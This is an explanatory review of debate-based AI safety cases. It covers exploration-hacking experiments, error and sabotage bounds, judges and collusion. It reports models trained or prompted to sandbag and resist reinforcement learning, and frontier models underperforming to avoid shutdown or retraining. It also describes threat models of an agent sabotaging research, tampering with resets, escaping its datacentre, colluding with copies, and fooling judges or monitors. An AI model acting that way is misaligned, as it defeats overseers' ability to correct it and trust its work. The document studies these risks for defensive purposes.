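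Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on selected programming or biology tasks. On one set of programming tasks, the model passed about 65% of the tests when it was not holding back and about 20% when it was. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded good performance. Versions weakly trained to hold back recovered, but the performance of strongly trained versions stayed flat. Models that were only instructed to underperform generally recovered most of their ability.

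These results are less reassuring than earlier ones from Redwood Research, which reported that reinforcement learning was reasonably efficient at restoring abilities in models trained to hide them behind a password. The newer experiments show that a model can resist at least one realistic form of reinforcement learning, and can do so selectively, since some models kept learning on other tasks.

Training the models to imitate good answers worked much better. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the hidden ability returned after about 10 training steps on the biology questions and about 100 on the programming tasks. The programming examples came from a smaller model, with the poor ones filtered out. Imitation avoids the problem because the developer supplies the behaviour, so the model doesn't have to try it first.

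For debate, Redwood Research proposes training critics to point out flaws that people have inserted or already know about. It also suggests training several different models together on the best strategy that any of them finds, so that holding back would require all of them to avoid the same strategies. Human examples can't directly teach a critic to make criticisms that no person would think of. Redwood Research hopes that correcting a few slips would make the model hold back less in general, leading to more slips and further corrections. It describes its evidence for this as limited and partly inconclusive.

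Fine-grained rewards also helped prevent models from resisting training. Jang and colleagues found it harder to build models that resisted on tasks scored by many tests than on multiple-choice questions. A debate judge that gives only a win or a loss offers little of this protection.

### Holding back in debate training

Brown and colleagues tested the problem in debate itself. In the experiment with the frozen liar, they first trained a critic to accept false claims about health, which reduced the share it caught from 56% to 8%. They then trained the critic with judges that, when it accepted a health lie, penalised it with probability $c$ and otherwise rewarded it.

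The correct verdict earned 1 and accepting a lie earned $1-c$ on average, so honesty was the best policy with every judge tested. A theorem about the game's best policy would have applied equally to all the judges, but the training results differed by judge. Even when $c$ was 1, the critic caught only about 74% of the lies after 6,380 steps and was still improving, while a critic without the earlier training had levelled off near 90%. The gap between the two critics was larger with weaker judges, but the experiment can't show whether the smaller penalty or the noisier reward caused this.

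In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained debaters by self-play, starting from a model they had taught to answer every question wrongly. They prompted the debaters to keep answering health questions wrongly and to answer all other questions normally. Accuracy recovered well on the other questions but much more slowly on health questions, especially in longer debates.

The mix of training questions caused this result, although it looked like successful exploration hacking. The transcripts were evidence against that explanation, because the debaters often revealed why they were choosing wrong answers and the judges penalised them for it. Only about 14% of the training questions were about health, and learning on the rest barely carried over to them. When Brown and colleagues raised the share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on health questions and the others. When they removed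 the instruction to underperform, learning carried over almost perfectly.

The researchers call this breakdown generalisation splitting. It weakens the case for the hoped-for cascade, because correcting the model on one kind of question did little to correct it on the other. It also means that even if a reviewer sees the model penalised for clumsy attempts to hold back, they can't conclude that training is removing the behaviour. Changing the mix of questions worked here because the researchers knew which topic to add, and a developer in a real case wouldn't know that.

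Brown and colleagues use the result to argue for a broader view. For training to remove a behaviour, five things have to happen:

1. Training includes questions that would bring out the behaviour.
2. The model sometimes departs from it.
3. Those departures change the reward.
4. The change in reward leads to an update of the model.
5. The update carries over to other questions.

A failure at any step can preserve the behaviour, whether or not the model planned it. In the self-play experiment, the first four steps worked and the fifth failed. A reviewer can check each step using a different record, such as the mix of topics for the first and results on untrained topics for the fifth. Ordinary flaws in training can have the same effect as deliberate avoidance, so there is less reason to concentrate on deliberate avoidance.

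### Whether current models do this

Jang and colleagues also tested leading commercial models that nobody had trained to hold back. In one set of tests, the prompt described a simulated training run in which high scores would lead to shutdown or retraining. When given little further information, most models answered honestly or withheld dangerous knowledge for safety reasons. When the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a plan, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the dishonest answers were still ordinary sandbagging, with no reasoning about how training would change the model.

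In a second set of trials, 12 models could discover similar information by reading files. They both reasoned about avoiding training updates and underperformed in 23.3% of trials when the most information was available, and in 17.9% when the least was. With 20 trials per model in each condition, this difference is about 1.5 standard errors, even if the trials are independent. The rates also varied a lot between models.

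Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about exploration hacking but lack a natural tendency to act on it. That is a fair reading of the tests with little prompting, but the 17.9% figure is too high to dismiss, even in an artificial setting. Another language model made the classifications by reading the reasoning, so some may be wrong. The tests also covered only single responses, so they provide no evidence about whether a frontier model could defeat an equilibrium claim by continuing to hold back while reinforcement learning changed its weights.

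A monitoring model was good at distinguishing Jang and colleagues' models from weaker but honest ones, even when it saw only their final outputs. But the sandbagging models reasoned openly about underperforming, and the experiments used one model family and one training algorithm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that reading transcripts was ineffective when models could avoid such reasoning and imitate ordinary weakness. Its researchers thought today's models probably could not hide sandbagging reliably without specific training, but they gave no strong assurance of this. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) notes that researchers usually test a detector on a single purpose-built model, which is a weak basis for trusting it on others.

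*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. A detector has to flag the models that hold back without flagging those that don't, while a developer can apply the same corrective training to both. This helps the equilibrium argument, which requires the gap to be small, whatever its cause. However, the evidence that removal works comes from small models and from tasks for which someone could supply good answers. Brown and colleagues also used small models and quiz questions, and tested no realistic countermeasure. The predictor, the heuristic explanations and the susceptibility analysis remain proposals, with no reported test on a frontier model trained by debate.

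## From a small gap to a limit on harm

Even a perfect exploration guarantee would show only that the players are not passing up much reward. The reader of a safety case wants to know how often the system will be wrong and how much harm its errors could do. The developer therefore has to convert that gap in reward into a share of wrong answers, and that share into a limit on harm.

### How many wrong answers a gap allows

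Suppose that every wrong answer costs the proposer at least $m$ in expected reward, compared with giving the right answer to the same question against the same critic. Call $m$ the margin. If the proposer is wrong on a share $e$ of the questions, a policy that corrected those answers and changed nothing else would earn at least $em$ more. The proposer's gap $g$ is the most that any change of policy could earn, so

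$$em\le g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e\le \frac gm$$

In the earlier payoff example, honest answers won 70% of debates against the trained critic and dishonest ones won 35%, a margin of 0.35. The proposer's gap was 0.035, so at most $0.035/0.35=10\%$ of its answers could be wrong, which is exactly how often it was dishonest.

The equilibrium critic in the same game always attacks vaguely. Honest answers win 60% of debates against it and dishonest ones win 50%, so the margin is only 0.1. A gap of 0.035 would then allow 35% wrong answers. More training can shrink the gap without improving the limit. If the gap fell to 0.01 while the critic shifted to vague attacks, the limit would still be 10%. With the misled judge, the margin at equilibrium is zero, so even a gap of zero would not limit the error rate.

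A developer can estimate the margin by comparing the rewards for right and wrong answers on questions with known answers. The agent score difference described earlier is one such measure. But the wrong answers have to be ones that the trained proposer would give. Training favours the errors that the judge finds most convincing, so randomly chosen wrong answers would make the margin look too large.

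The formula also needs an upper limit on the gap, and challengers give only a lower limit. If the best challenger gained 0.007, dividing by 0.35 gives an error rate of 2%, but the proposer could be wrong much more often.

Two further assumptions are easy to overlook. The proposer must be able to find the right answer, because the gap compares only policies that are open to it. If no permitted model can solve a problem, a wrong answer to that problem costs nothing. The judge must also reward the right answer. If either assumption fails on a share $u$ of the questions, the developer has to add those questions separately:

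$$e\le u+\frac gm$$

Even this version assumes that the improved policy could leave its answers to those questions alone. If it can't tell which questions they are, giving the right answer everywhere might cost it up to the full range of rewards, $R$, on each of them. The limit then becomes

$$e\le u+\frac{g+uR}{m}$$

With $u=1\%$, $R=1$ and the original gap and margin, this gives about 14% instead of 11%. With a margin of 0.1, it gives 46% instead of 36%.

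Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof for prover-estimator debate has the same form. Its margin is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/256 with a stability number of 4 and three levels. In the earlier example, the theorem limited errors to 5%. Up to 2% comes from questions on which stability or provability fails, 1% from the inaccuracy that remains in even a good estimator, and 2% from what the two players could gain by switching. Both players' gaps count because the margin is measured against a nearly ideal estimator rather than the trained one.

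The theorem's conditions are so strict because the margin is small. One question on which the assumptions fail can reduce the reward by a whole unit, which equals the total margin on 256 ordinary questions. Each extra level of debate divides the margin by four, so the same gap allows four times as many errors.

### Keeping the error rate down after deployment

These limits apply only to questions like those in training, and a research agent will soon face different ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore have the developer keep training the agent on the work it does. Every answer and action goes through a debate with the same rewards as before, and the developer updates the model every $k$ steps. When the work changes, the agent may do badly until it has learned from the new cases.

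This is acceptable only if little harm can happen in the meantime. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. Let $H$ (Christiano's symbol is $\rho$) be the most any single decision could change the value of the outcome. Let $k$ be the number of decisions made before the model has learned from new data, and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system should be of order $Hk\sqrt T$.

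Debate does not provide a perfect objective, so Buhl and colleagues add a term for the share of errors $\varepsilon'$ that remains at equilibrium:

$$O\!\left(Hk\sqrt T+H\varepsilon' T\right)$$

The $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The term with $\sqrt T$ is the loss from adapting to new work, and the other is the loss from errors that persist after the agent has adapted. If $k=10$ and $\varepsilon'=2\%$, the two terms are $1{,}000H$ and $200H$ after 10,000 decisions, and $10{,}000H$ and $20{,}000H$ after a million. The loss from adapting becomes small per decision, but the remaining errors can keep adding $0.02H$ per decision for as long as the system runs. The developer has to show that the total stays acceptable over the whole deployment. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand, even if every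 decision is low-stakes.

The proof of the $\sqrt T$ term, like the earlier regret bounds for gradient descent, holds only for convex losses. Christiano still expects a similar result for neural networks. He argues that if gradient descent can't find the best model, the fair comparison is with the best model it can learn, and that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This argument is reasonable for a research programme, but in a safety case it makes the claim about deployment, like the claim about training, depend on the unanswered question of whether gradient descent finds the honest policy.

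The delay also matters within a single run. Suppose a new kind of project raises the agent's error rate to 30%. If the developer updates the model every 50 actions, the agent makes about 15 errors before the first update. If the updates come every 500 actions, a run of 200 actions ends before any correction, with about 60 errors. The limit $\varepsilon$ in the safety case therefore has to hold for the worst run, not just on average over the deployment.

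Buhl and colleagues would want evidence that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model. They also note that continued training may make the agent more capable, so sabotage could take fewer actions than the developer assumed. The judge may get worse, as it slowly did in the Google DeepMind experiments. The developer would have to repeat its measurements during deployment instead of relying on those made at launch.

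### From bad actions to sabotage

Buhl and colleagues identify three ways the agent could cause unacceptable harm. It could produce false research, send out malicious code with its results, or escape from the datacentre. They work through only the first. Because they can't tell where the judge fails, they assume that every error does as much damage as a skilled adversary could make it do. They then ask how many bad actions the agent would need for its sabotage to succeed.

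Suppose that a run consists of 200 actions, that the agent's error rate is 2%, and that sabotage takes 10 bad actions. The expected number of errors is 4. If errors occur independently, the chance of 10 or more is

$$\sum_{j=10}^{200}\binom{200}{j}\,0.02^{\,j}\;0.98^{\,200-j}\approx 0.0075$$

or about 0.75%. But an agent that wanted to sabotage research would not scatter its errors at random. It could take 10 bad actions in 40% of its runs and none in the others, and its error rate would still be 2%. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, shows that no other pattern is worse. If $X$ is the number of bad actions in a run, then

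$$P(X\ge 10)\le\frac{E[X]}{10}=\frac{4}{10}=40\%$$

| Error rate | Chance of sabotage per run if errors are independent | Highest possible chance if the agent concentrates its errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.75% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 0.00001% | 10% |

Halving the error rate greatly reduces the risk if errors are independent, but only halves it if the agent can concentrate them. To bring the worst-case risk down to 0.1% per run, the developer would need an error rate of 1 in 20,000. With a margin of 0.1, that requires a gap of no more than 0.000005, which is far too small to detect in a few thousand debates.

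Buhl and colleagues propose to support this step by calculating the expected number of bad actions, using a probability distribution for the error rate. The expected number is not enough, because an expected 4 bad actions is compatible with a risk anywhere from negligible to 40%. They also assume that the agent is as adversarial as its training allows, so only the figures for concentrated errors fit their argument. A developer who wants to use the lower figures needs evidence that errors are independent.

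Some of that evidence is easy to collect, because the developer can count the errors in each run whose work people or programs can check. If errors were independent and occurred at a 2% rate, the variance in the number of errors per run would be about 3.9, compared with 24 under the worst pattern. A high variance would refute independence, but a low one would be reassuring only if the agent behaves the same whether or not its work is easy to check.

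The estimate that sabotage takes 10 bad actions needs as much scrutiny as the error rate. It comes from threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack would have to proceed. If sabotage took only 5 bad actions, the chance of enough errors for sabotage would rise from 0.75% to 37%, assuming errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what should count as an action. If the developer divided the same run into 2,000 smaller steps with a 2% error rate, it would expect 40 errors and would have to re-estimate how many of those steps sabotage requires.

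Risk also adds up over a deployment. At 0.75% per run, the chance of at least one successful sabotage in 100 independent runs is about 53%. The risk would be higher if the agent could spread one plan over several runs. Ten runs would contain about 40 errors, and the plan would need only one bad action from each run. The developer resets the datacentre after every run to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues list two ways the reset could fail. The agent might tamper with it, or copies of the agent might coordinate without communicating, because they are the same model and can predict what the others would do.

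### Five checks with one blind spot

A separately trained checker runs $n$ debates on the agent's final paper, which has to pass all of them. Suppose a single debate misses 20% of bad papers. If five debates failed independently, a bad paper would pass all of them with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%.

Repeated debates with the same model and the same judge are unlikely to be independent. Let $s$ be the share of bad papers with a flaw that none of the checks can detect, and let $q$ be the chance that a single check misses any other flaw. Then a bad paper passes $n$ checks with probability

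$$s+(1-s)q^n$$

If $s$ is 15% and $q$ is about 6%, a single check still misses 20% of bad papers. Five checks miss 15%, and a hundred would do no better, because extra checks remove only the random misses.

The share $s$ may also grow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. An agent trained against debate verdicts would face similar pressure towards the errors that debate misses. If all its bad papers ended up in the blind spot, five checks would catch none of them.

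Changing the checks is therefore more useful than repeating them. The developer could use a checker from another model family, rerun the paper's main experiment, or give a sample of papers to people who have not seen the debates. To estimate $s$, the developer could plant flaws of various kinds in good papers and see which flaws every check misses. According to Buhl and colleagues, the checker also needs an exploration guarantee, so the final check can't make up for the lack of one.

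### Harm that an error limit does not cover

A low error rate is little help if one action can do unacceptable damage. Suppose a single exported file could carry a successful attack. At a 2% error rate, about 98% of runs with 200 actions would contain at least one error if errors were independent, and under the worst-case assumption any of those errors could be the attack. Retraining would come too late to prevent the damage.

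Buhl and colleagues have two ideas for such high-stakes settings. First, the developer could have the agent propose many candidate actions and use them for something like online training before carrying any out. They think this might support the claim about drift, but would only partly support the claim that the remaining errors are harmless. Second, they find it plausible that human judges tend to miss minor errors and catch severe ones. A developer could test this by planting errors of known severity and comparing how often judges catch them. Without good results, the case for a high-stakes deployment would have to rely on containment or on evidence about the model's aims.

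An agent might also behave honestly only when it expects an update. Continued training makes this harder in a low-stakes deployment, since any action may lead to an update, but it does little to prevent actions that the agent knows debate will not catch. Behavioural tests can check for this by giving the agent an apparent opportunity to do harm unobserved, and they are more convincing if the agent cannot distinguish them from its ordinary work. Interpretability could add further evidence, for example by showing whether the network represents being observed and whether that representation affects its actions.

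The error limit also does not cover answers that are true but misleading. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper may pass a debate on whether it contains untrue claims and still frame its results harmfully. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes a more general form of the problem. For example, when researchers ask a model which experiments to run first, its advice may be sound every time but systematically omit things the researchers have overlooked.

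Such an agent can have an error rate and a gap of zero. If it has four equally good suggestions for each of ten questions, it can choose among more than a million sets of correct advice. It could pick the set that best serves a hidden aim without losing any reward.

A comment on the proposal argues that this example is a case of unused ability. If the judge would recognise the omission once someone pointed it out, an answer that mentioned the overlooked problem should earn more reward, and the agent's silence would add to its gap. That seems right, and it narrows the problem to harms that a judge can't recognise even with a good explanation and plans whose parts look harmless when the judge sees them one at a time.

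Pfau and Irving propose a game to make such plans harder. The critic secretly chooses a test that picks out some kind of answer, and the proposer then answers. The critic wins only if the answer passes the test and the critic can produce a similar answer that fails it but earns about the same reward. A proposer that always favours one kind of answer is predictable and loses, so it does better by varying its choices. As a starting point, Pfau and Irving aim only to limit the chance of a harmful answer to one half, and even this requires every harmful answer to have a similar harmless one with about the same reward.

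The same commenter objects that the game could push a well-behaved proposer towards harmful answers, because the critic might choose tests that pick out harmless answers. The commenter would rather penalise the model for departing from what a careful person would have written. The proposal's defence is that most of the critic's tests would have nothing to do with harm. No experiment has settled the matter yet. Meanwhile, a developer can plant an oversight in a research plan and see whether the agent mentions it, or compare the agent's advice across many projects to look for a consistent slant.

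### When separate arguments add up

Combining several imperfect arguments, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, can greatly reduce the probability of failure if the arguments fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts a failure probability of 0.01 with one of 0.0000000001 for stacked safeguards that fail independently. Five safeguards that each have a 0.01 probability of failing would give the second figure. But if there is even a 0.1% chance of a fact that would defeat all five, the probability of failure is at least 0.1%, ten million times higher.

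The benefit of adding a second argument depends on how often it fails in cases where the first has already failed. Suppose that an equilibrium argument would wrongly pass 20% of dangerous systems and that behavioural tests would wrongly pass 15%. If the two are independent, both fail on 3% of dangerous systems. Now suppose that most of the systems that fool the equilibrium argument recognise when developers are watching, and that 60% of all those that fool it also behave well in the tests. Adding the tests then reduces failures from 20% to 12%, which is useful but a much smaller reduction than if the two were independent.

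Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each support the safety of a new model but all assume the same theory of how such models behave. A developer that treats the papers as independent evidence will greatly underestimate the risk. Bowkis and colleagues attribute such connections to AI systems doing research that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and studies that share methods and assumptions.

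Checking the evidence in pairs may not reveal the connection. Suppose three tests each mislead the developer half the time. The first two are independent, and the third misleads exactly when both or neither of the first two do. Any two of the tests are independent, but all three mislead together 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

Connections between failures can also appear suddenly. If a later model learned to manipulate its own training, every argument that relied on its inability to do so would fail at the same time.

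A developer can look for shared weaknesses by listing each argument's defeaters side by side. If the same model judges the debates and grades the behavioural tests, a bias in that model belongs on both lists. An agent's ability to recognise when it is being trained or tested also belongs on both. An interpretability method may avoid both problems because it does not depend on the agent's outputs, but not if researchers developed it on models built to misbehave in ways the agent would not.

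A more direct test is to build models that pass the equilibrium checks despite a known fault, and count how many the other methods catch. This estimates how often the second argument fails when the first has failed. The developer can reasonably multiply the two arguments' failure rates if this conditional rate is close to the second argument's usual failure rate, and if a search for shared defeaters has found none that is both plausible and serious. Otherwise the developer should use the higher conditional rate. If it has no good estimate of that rate, it should claim no more than its strongest single argument supports.

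For larger collections of evidence, Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of claims with probabilities on the links between them. An assumption that supports ten results appears once in the network, so doubt about it lowers confidence in all ten. The network can include only the connections that someone has noticed. Relying on a few key papers would make the connections simpler, but if an AI agent chooses the papers, the developer has to trust its choice.

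Debate may not be able to do this weighing itself. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols do not satisfactorily recombine correlated, uncertain subclaims. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because its estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. But ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about $10^{30}$. This limitation matters especially for the research agent in the 2025 sketch, because its papers could become evidence in the safety case for the next system.

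## Is the training gap the decisive weakness?

Theorists can prove how debate works at equilibrium, but nobody can yet show that a training run has reached one, so training looks like the argument's decisive weakness. Other researchers worry more about the judge, the rules of the debate or the change from training to deployment, and some think a developer may not need an equilibrium.

The earlier limit on the error rate, $e\le u+g/m$, shows how these worries relate. Better training reduces the gap $g$. A better judge or better rules increase the margin $m$ and can reduce $u$, the share of questions on which the proposer can't find the right answer or the judge doesn't reward it. In the earlier example, either halving the gap or doubling the margin would lower the limit from 11% to 6%. The formula gives no reason to rank training above the judge or the rules, and it covers only questions like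 those in training.

### The case for training

Guan and Hou take the firmest position, writing in their abstract that the players either converge to degenerate strategies, which exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or collapse into uninformative equilibria. But the prover in their experiment barely changed, so the experiment can't show what strategies the players would eventually learn.

The Go results are better evidence. Go has exact rules and no judge to mislead, yet KataGo still lost nearly every game to an opponent trained against it. A training failure can therefore ruin the outcome even if the rest of the game is sound.

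There is also little theory to fill the gap. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds very little earlier work on learning in debate. It describes two models in which the debaters repeatedly play a game with a fixed table of payoffs, and their average play converges to equilibrium. However, the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides, and both models assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

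Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful. They interpret their theorem to mean, intuitively, that designers can write debate rules under which training AI systems to win produces mostly correct behaviour. However, the theorem supports this only if training gets close enough to equilibrium.

Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. But she did not think the work should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She was more excited about experiments that make debate work in practice than about pure theory.

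Buhl and colleagues call the missing exploration guarantee a major gap, but they also count good human judgement among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### A judge that rewards the wrong thing

If the judge favours some falsehoods, better training can make the proposer less honest, as happened in the invented game described earlier, where the judge was misled. In the image experiment, the judge still made errors even when both players played perfectly.

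The Google DeepMind team suspects that this problem is general. In its blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, it hypothesises that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws unless something in the process prevents it. The team thinks debate might do so.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the training algorithm. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model by self-play on school mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a language model judge as the reward. The judge's approval rate rose from about 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. The researchers then kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points,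 and the judge's approval rate did not inflate.

In one set of measurements, the judge at first accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but only 6 points more often after self-play. This difference corresponds to the margin $m$, so the same training gap would allow about five times as many wrong answers. The experiment concerns training against a judge in general and does not measure how much a debate critic would help.

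Telling the judge to be careful is not enough. In the runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge to be objective and ignore persuasive language, but the proposer still learned to fool it.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show in theoretical work that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Extra judges help only if they make different errors.

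Self-play may push judges towards shared errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also checked the answers with judges from three model families. After one round of self-play, all three families accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. A developer who adds judges should therefore measure their agreement after training as well as before.

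### People and models as judges

The October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compares people and language models as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about 10 scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half the human judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Nobody trained the debaters to win, so the study provides evidence about judges but not about training.

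Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard from only one adviser. The study split 507 people across five conditions, and these percentages imply that only 92 were in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished about 1.5 standard errors above it. The two groups' final scores differ by about 1.2 standard errors. Debate corrected some mistaken people, but these results are weak evidence that it makes people reliable judges.

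The results for models were mixed. With no belief planted in the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to about 48%. When the researchers planted false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from about 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%.

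These results matter for a safety case because they show that a debate can make some judges more accurate and others less accurate. Buhl and colleagues plan to use a model that simulates human judgement, so a developer would have to check that the model and the people it simulates respond to debates in the same way. The results do not show that people are better judges than models. The commercial models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. Without a planted belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was still more accurate after its decline than the people were after their improvement.

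The study also tested juries. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, but individual judges in the same data reached 61.3%, so voting added little. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion among people after the debate made no difference.

When the judges were AI models, their diversity mattered more than their number. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when seven judges based on different models discussed the debate. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. These results modestly support the theoretical case for diverse juries, but no one has tested whether the benefit remains when debaters are trained against them.

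*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives another reason to focus on the judge. In one pairing of Qwen models, where debate helped overall, the judge accepted 87.5% of correct answers when the critic was right about them but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains part of the difference, but the researchers think the judge mostly deferred to the critic. A judge that defers in this way is useful only as long as the critic is trying to be right.

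### Rules that reward false criticism

Wells and colleagues' critic learned to condemn every solution, which they attribute to the rules of their game. The critic earned reward only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it had the last word. The researchers expect the same pattern with other models and tasks. The Google DeepMind team, which had to limit the length of critiques, points out that the critic also has the advantage of choosing its attack after seeing the answer, while the proposer has to write an answer that will withstand any attack.

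Untrained critics invent objections much less often than trained ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics who were free to agree with the proposer invented objections in 0.8–1.7% of cases on visual puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on programming problems. This fits the view that rewarding critics for attacking teaches them to invent objections. But the models and tasks also differed from those in the training experiments, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

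One remedy is to reward the critic for more than winning. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a plan to train players in a game where agreement earns nothing, and both players lose reward if they are both wrong. Applying that penalty requires the true answer, which a developer lacks on the tasks that most need debate. A commenter addressed as Julian objected that the paper's existing set-up, in which the critic may agree, sounded more like a grader with extra steps than adversarial debate. He thinks oversight research has to test the adversarial setting.

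Making debate less competitive also has a drawback. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski quotes Vojtech Kovarik's warning that if the players' rewards do not sum to zero, they may protect their joint total by not mentioning each other's flaws.

Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a false criticism, or having both players make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these repairs would produce a sound game or only lead to subtler failures. Word limits are also a problem because explaining why a short, misleading claim is wrong can take much longer than making it, as a commenter on Demski's post illustrates with everyday arguments.

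The rules and the judge are hard to separate. A false criticism earns reward only because the judge believes it, so a judge that checked each claim would remove the incentive to make one without any change to the rules. Some proposals change both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate only for the less precise ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

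### Does a developer need an equilibrium?

The Google DeepMind team keeps only the proposer's first answer, so it may not need the players to reach an equilibrium. In its experiment and in the one by Wells and colleagues, the proposer's answers improved even though the critics misbehaved, and nobody had to show that the players had reached an equilibrium.

The team's purpose is also more limited than that of a safety case. The team wants to reduce mistakes in the reward, because a model that often succeeds by cheating may learn that the ends justify the means. Debate only has to give better rewards than the available alternatives to serve this purpose. A developer who claims that the system is safe has to show how often it is wrong, and a better reward doesn't establish that error rate on questions without known answers. Without the equilibrium claim, the developer has to estimate the rate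 another way, such as by checking the finished answers.

An obvious objection to relying on a critic at all is that two misaligned players could collude to fool the judge. The Google DeepMind team accepts that this could easily happen if a developer used debate to control models that might already be misaligned. But it argues that training begins with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and that each player then gets more reward by exposing the other. The team describes this as locally precluding collusion.

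This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how the model behaves at the start of training. If the critic almost never exposed flaws, training would hardly reinforce doing so, by the earlier calculation about rarely used strategies. A developer would therefore need evidence about the starting model, such as how often it reports flaws that researchers have planted in the work of another copy.

Developers would need to renew the evidence regularly. The Google DeepMind team expects current AI systems to provide the rewards for training the next generation, so an undetected fault in one generation could affect the starting point of the next. Wells and colleagues also suspect that the effects of a model's starting point may fade as reinforcement learning continues. If they are right, a model that begins with no tendency to collude might still acquire one later, so the rules would have to discourage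 collusion throughout training.

### Lies that training might not find

The discussion so far has treated incomplete training as a problem for the developer. In his exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski considers whether it might help instead.

Demski's argument assumes that every bad argument has a refutation that a human judge would accept. In his version of the game, the judge assesses each statement as it is made. A player gains 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation, the other player loses 2, and conceding scores 0. If one player gives a false refutation, an honest opponent immediately answers with a true one, so honesty is an equilibrium.

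The difficulty is that honest arguments may also have refutations that persuade the judge, even though they are false. Shah distinguishes three cases:

- If every honest line of argument soon reaches a point that nobody can convincingly refute, honesty always wins and is the only equilibrium.
- If most lines of argument end this way but some go on indefinitely, honesty usually pays, but in places a dishonest strategy does equally well.
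- If every statement has a convincing refutation, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. No scoring rule that relies on the judge can then make honesty the only equilibrium.

Demski treats the last case as the cautious assumption, because a sufficiently intelligent opponent might find a way to persuade a person of anything. He still sees some hope, since false refutations may be much harder to find than true ones, and training might settle on honest play because the players never discover the lies that would win. Shah agrees that this argument could be used to claim that debate leads to honest policies in practice.

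An invented example shows how this hope depends on the amount of search. Suppose one attempt in 100 finds a true refutation of a lie, and one in 10,000 finds a convincing but false refutation of an honest argument.

| Attempts | Chance of finding a true refutation | Chance of finding a convincing false one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
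| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Honesty has a large advantage after 1,000 attempts and almost none after 100,000. Demski's scoring makes the change more abrupt. Suppose that a critic exposes a lie and earns 1 point, but the liar has a chance $q$ of finding a convincing false reply that costs the critic 2. Ignoring later turns, the critic's expected reward is

$$1-2q$$

Once $q$ exceeds one half, which takes about 7,000 attempts in this example, the critic does better by conceding, so the first player can lie without opposition. Shah pointed out this weakness, and Demski accepted that keeping $q$ below one half in every case is a demanding requirement.

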